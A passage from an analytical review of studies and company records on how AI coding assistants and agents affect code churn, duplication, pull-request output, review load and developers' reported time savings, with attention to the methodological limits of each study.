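| 2022 | 41.0% | 20.5% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 42.3% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 5.5% |

Harding and Kloster concluded that AI assistants were discouraging code reuse. They argued that completion tools constantly offer new lines but never suggest moving or deleting old ones. They also projected that churn would reach 7.1% in 2024, about double its 2021 level. The projection was widely cited, including in DORA's 2024 report. They produced it by asking a version of GPT-4 to fit a curve to the existing data.

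GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million lines and to the end of 2024. It reported fourfold growth in cloned code, and copy-pasted lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. GitClear had earlier projected that moved lines would still be slightly ahead in 2024.

### What the trend can show

GitClear did not know which lines AI had written, so Harding and Kloster assumed that nobody used Copilot in 2021, that 5% to 10% of developers used it in 2022 and that 30% did in 2023. They reported a correlation of 0.98 between these percentages and churn. Almost any two things that rose over those few years would correlate strongly, so the correlation adds little to the observation that churn rose while Copilot spread.

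The timing of the decline also casts doubt on AI's role. The share of moved lines fell by 4.3 percentage points in 2022, although Copilot became publicly available only in June of that year and GitClear itself estimates that few developers used it. The share fell by 3.6 points in 2023, when use had supposedly reached 30%. If AI were the main cause, the larger drop should have come in 2023. Something else was probably already reducing the share, such as a change in which companies supplied data or in how much time they gave developers to tidy up old code.

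Percentages can also mislead when the total changes. If a team goes from changing 100 lines to changing 150 and moves 25 lines each time, its moved share drops from 25% to 17%, although it reorganises as much code as before. Churn includes routine revision as well as mistakes, so a developer who saves rough drafts to the shared project and improves them over the next few days will produce more churn than a colleague who waits until her code is finished.

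GitClear probably understates duplication in one respect, because it counts copy-pasted lines only when the copies appear in the same commit, and so misses code copied from earlier commits. Duplication also adds work more directly than churn does, since each copy has to be corrected separately. The trend is good evidence that the code in GitClear's sample became more repetitive, but weak evidence about how much of that AI caused. Harding is GitClear's chief executive, and the 2024 report recommends tools such as GitClear for detecting the problems it describes. Outsiders can't recheck the two thirds of the data that are private.

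### Two academic tests

Researchers can better estimate AI's effect if they know when a project began using it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, the AI code editor that most participants in METR's first study used. It compared how each project changed after adoption with how similar projects without Cursor changed over the same period. This comparison removes trends that affected both groups, which GitClear's yearly averages cannot do.

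Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by about 30% and stayed up, and a measure of the code's complexity rose by 41%. Projects that accumulated more warnings and complexity later slowed down. Adoption was not random, so a team might have started using Cursor at the beginning of a burst of work that would have produced more and messier code anyway. Some of the comparison projects may also have used other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller. The warnings are for possible faults, and users may never notice most of them.

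Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to work with. Some of their 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. The AI users took 30.7% less time at the median. Other participants were then randomly assigned some of the resulting code to extend without AI.

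Developers who inherited AI-assisted code worked slightly faster than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was also no significant overall difference in an automated score of code quality. The score comes from CodeScene, which employs Borg, but the company sells tools for finding bad code and so had little to gain from this result. The experiment can't rule out a small negative effect, but it is evidence against the idea that code becomes hard to maintain merely because AI helped write it.

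The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. In the experiment, everyone built the same feature, so AI had little opportunity to increase the amount of code the next person inherited. The Cursor projects added a large amount of code within weeks. Each piece might be as easy to change as human-written code while the whole project becomes harder to understand because there is more of it. Borg and colleagues name two risks for future research to examine, excess code and developers understanding less of what they have built. Their two-stage experiment on one small application could not have detected either.

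## What company records show since agents began writing much of the code

METR's follow-up lost some of its most informative tasks because developers didn't want to do them without AI. Company records of ordinary work don't have this gap, because they cover everyone who submitted code and go back to the months before each person used an agent. But companies didn't assign AI use at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Two studies from 2026 did this in different ways.

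### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed customer-support software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for Cursor and then Claude Code, without limits on use.

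The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They include telemetry, or automatic records of how people use software, so He and colleagues could see when each developer started using AI and how much code it wrote for them. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as created by AI.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. New hires don't explain the rise, because the 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output by slightly more. But the rise could have come from the company changing how it divided up work or pushing everyone harder.

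### Separating AI's effect from everything else

To deal with this, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as did the earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Suppose Ana opened 20 pull requests a month before she used AI and 30 afterwards. Over the same months Ben, who didn't use AI, went from 10 to 12. Ana's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and Ben's by 1.2. If Ana's would also have grown by 1.2 without AI, then AI accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, a gain of 25%. Ana's higher output at the start doesn't affect the estimate, because the method compares only how much each person's output changed.

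This method can attribute to AI an increase that has another cause. Ana may have moved to an easier project in the month she started using AI, and would have reached 27 pull requests anyway. In that case, AI's real effect is 11%, and the method wrongly attributes the rest of the increase to AI. A check by He and colleagues found that developers' output was flat before they started using AI, but it can't detect something else that changed in the same month.

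Developers at the company started using AI at different times, so someone who started in November could serve as a comparison for someone who started in July. Using the July starter as a comparison for the November starter is less reliable, because if the July starter's output is still rising as they get better at using AI, the November starter's gain will look too small.

The main estimate comes from a model that can be written, leaving out random variation, as

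log *y* = *a* + *m* + 0.11·*AI* + 0.025·log(1 + *L*)

Here *y* is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month, *a* is a constant for that developer, and *m* is a constant for that calendar month, which accounts for anything that affected all developers at once. *AI* is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise. *L* is the number of lines AI had written for them up to the previous month. The 0.11 corresponds to a rise in output of about 12% when someone starts using AI. At the level of use in April 2026, the last term adds about 0.27, so the two terms together multiply output by *e*^0.38, or 1.46.

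Most of that 1.46 depends on the term for accumulated use, which is less reliable. Developers with more to ship will have AI write more lines, so *L* may be high because output was high. He and colleagues describe this part as an association and are more confident in its direction than its size.

Their other estimates, which treat AI's effect as a single average step, vary widely. The simplest model gives a 42% rise, which falls to 22% after adjusting for calendar month. Two methods that compare each person only with colleagues who had not yet started give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these last two methods understate the effect, because output rose across the whole company in early 2026 and the methods treat all of that rise as a calendar effect. There is some support for this argument, since 36 of the 113 developers they counted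 as never using AI had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-created, so the comparison group was benefiting too. The study is good evidence that AI raised the number of pull requests, but reasonable changes in method can make the estimated increase much smaller than "1.5 times" suggests.

### Who gained, and whether they gamed the target

Gains ranged from 27% for the most junior engineers to about 40% for senior ones, but the differences between engineering ranks were not statistically significant. Managers gained the most, at 86%, probably because many had been writing little code and AI let them return to it.

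The gains varied more with the age of the code. Output rose by 44% in repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. But the pattern fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down developers working on large, mature projects.

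The company had announced that it would count pull requests, but developers don't seem to have responded by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, and rose when individual developers started using AI. Developers worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain in output.

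New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, so the added work wasn't mostly routine maintenance either. Within each developer's own record, pull requests for new features rose to 2.1 times their earlier number and those for bug fixes to 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The increase in bug fixes could mean that developers were clearing old faults or that there were more new ones to fix. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs. They also couldn't tell how much the larger pull requests achieved. The number of files in each one stayed the same while the number of lines increased, which may mean that AI writes longer code for the same job.

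### The work that moved to reviewers

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. Over the study period, the share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages hide part of what happened, because the total was growing so fast. Applying the study's shares to every 100 pull requests at the start gives roughly this:

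| What a human did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, and the typical reviewer still did so about three times a month. Nearly all the extra pull requests were approved without comment or went through with no human review. Reviewers with twice the load probably read less carefully, though an approval without comment may still follow a careful reading.

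Pull requests that got a proper review also took longer. Before the number of pull requests rose sharply, the slowest tenth of those with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge or closure. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The slowest tenth of all merged pull requests got faster again in 2026, but mainly because so many changes were merged without waiting for review.

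None of this produced a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers who merged AI-created code were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because people can only reverse faults they notice, and the data didn't cover outages or how hard the code had become to maintain. In DORA's surveys, however, AI use was associated with more failed releases.

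He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, since it was keen on AI, had many new repositories and set no spending limits. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from less than $2 to roughly $19 per pull request. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

### Microsoft's command-line agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run by typing commands in a text window. Its data on pull requests and tool use at Microsoft run to the end of April 2026. Microsoft engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, including an agent mode, so the study estimates what the command-line agents added to the AI tools they already used.

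For their main result, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026 with engineers who never used one, divided at random into ten groups. They used a statistical model to estimate how the adopters' daily output had moved with the output of those groups over the previous 15 months, then forecast what the adopters would have merged from January to April if that relationship had continued. The adopters merged 24% more than forecast, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%.

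The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Open-source projects that adopted Cursor lost their early gain within about two months. This gain has lasted longer, but four months is still a short time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and found no effect at that date. This makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead, but they could still have worked on different things from others after January. For example, people who try a new tool in the first week of the year may also be starting new projects.

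The second half of the study compares each engineer's own weeks instead of comparing engineers with each other. In weeks when engineers used an agent on three days, they merged 15% more pull requests than in weeks when they didn't use one. With five or more days of use, they merged 50% more. This doesn't establish that using agents every day raises output, because the same pattern could appear if engineers both used agents more and merged more in weeks when they worked more days. Suppose an engineer merges one pull request each working day, with or without AI. In a full week, she uses the agent on five days and merges five pull requests. In a week with four days' leave, she doesn't use the agent and merges one. Comparing those weeks would make it look as if the agent had increased her output fivefold, even though it had no effect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat their result as an association,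 although they point to earlier research at Microsoft that adjusted for effort and still found gains.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found a larger gain in weeks with Copilot CLI (25%) than in weeks with Claude Code (11%). All three researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the seller of Copilot. They disclose this and call the result surprising, since developers outside the company generally preferred Claude Code. The engineers were not randomly assigned a tool, and some divisions had received Claude Code through a separate programme, so the gap may reflect different kinds of work. Copilot can also run Anthropic's models, so the figures don't cleanly compare the two companies' AI.

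### Why these are not randomized trials

Developers in these company records decided when to start using AI and how much to use it, whereas in the Copilot trials companies chose partly at random who would be offered the tool first. Some developers probably started when they had work that suited AI, or changed other habits at the same time, and either would make AI look more effective than it was. But the comparison groups at both companies also had access to some AI and could use tools and code that their colleagues had built with agents, which would make AI look less effective than it was.

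The Microsoft estimate of 24% is close to the 26% that Cui and colleagues found for Copilot in 2022 and 2023, but the similarity means little because the comparisons were different. Cui and colleagues compared a completion tool with no AI tool, while the Microsoft study compared agents with completion, chat and an older agent. Both 2026 studies found that developers merged more in their ordinary work after adopting agents, and that the increase lasted for months. Neither study provides a precise figure that another company could use for budgeting.

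### More merged code, and more value

InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its controls on quality and reliability. Anthropic's *Coding is no longer the constraint* (2026), a page about a talk by Spotify's chief architect, had reported a smaller increase of 60% in pull request frequency.

Many changes at Spotify are maintenance rather than new features. The company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests over several years, most without any human involvement, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. These keep software up to date and spare developers dull work. Agents can now take on harder maintenance, such as a recent Java migration across Spotify's backend services that took three days. But if the doubled total includes such changes,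 listeners did not necessarily get twice as many improvements.

In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Tyson Singer, who heads technology and platforms at the company, describes problems that came with the faster pace. In 2026, an automated upgrade passed Spotify's checks and then failed in the live product, where it affected users. Spotify strengthened its safeguards, made changes easier to reverse, and began scheduling automated changes for hours when the responsible team is at work. In its mobile app, individual releases looked healthy while small faults built up across them. Singer argues that AI-assisted code is not inherently worse, but that checks have to keep up with how fast people can now produce it. He has an interest in saying so, but he also attributes one of the year's notable failures, a long delay in publishing podcast videos, to ordinary mistakes in planning and monitoring rather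 than to AI.

Even code that works may not be worth having. Spotify tests many product changes on some of its users first. Its post *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?* reports that it rolls back 42% of the experiments it runs on Confidence, a testing platform it also sells to other companies. The code for those changes still had to be written, and may count as output. The figure doesn't show whether AI has made failed ideas more common. The post also refers to figures that Anthropic published about its own development, and warns about building eight times as fast without testing more. Anthropic's count of the code its staff merge each day measures only how much they change, and Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, benefits when that number is large.

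### Hours saved

Developers' own reports seem to show the opposite. Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking work, asks developers each year how much time AI saves them. The share who reported saving ten or more hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026 (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). Yet 87% of developers in the 2026 survey agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster, and 65% reported extra work reviewing AI's code (Inside IT, *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt*, 2026).

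The two surveys are not closely comparable. Atlassian surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries in 2025, and just over 1,100 developers and about 400 leaders worldwide in 2026, so some of the drop may come from who answered. Answers had also swung sharply between 2024, when most developers reported no real gain from AI, and 2025, when 99% reported saving time. Real working hours are unlikely to have changed that much in either direction. The ten-hour threshold also exaggerates small shifts, since someone who answers "ten" one year and "nine" the next drops out of the group.

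It is also possible that both the survey and the company records are right. A developer who uses AI to finish a task in half the time, and then starts another, has doubled her output but saved no hours. If her employer expects twice as many pull requests, she may feel busier than before. Inside IT reports that 60% of the employees surveyed, not counting leaders, said AI use was treated as a sign of productivity. InfoQ reports that 28% saw noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. Inside IT reports that 72% saw more friction, but this looks like a misreading, because the 72% left over from InfoQ's figure would include everyone who noticed no change.

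Atlassian's code records are again more favourable to AI tools than its survey. *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that teams merged 19% more pull requests with Rovo Dev, Atlassian's own AI tool. The company compared repositories that had adopted the tool with others that had not, so the doubts about self-selection apply here too. Atlassian also sells the tool and did the analysis itself.
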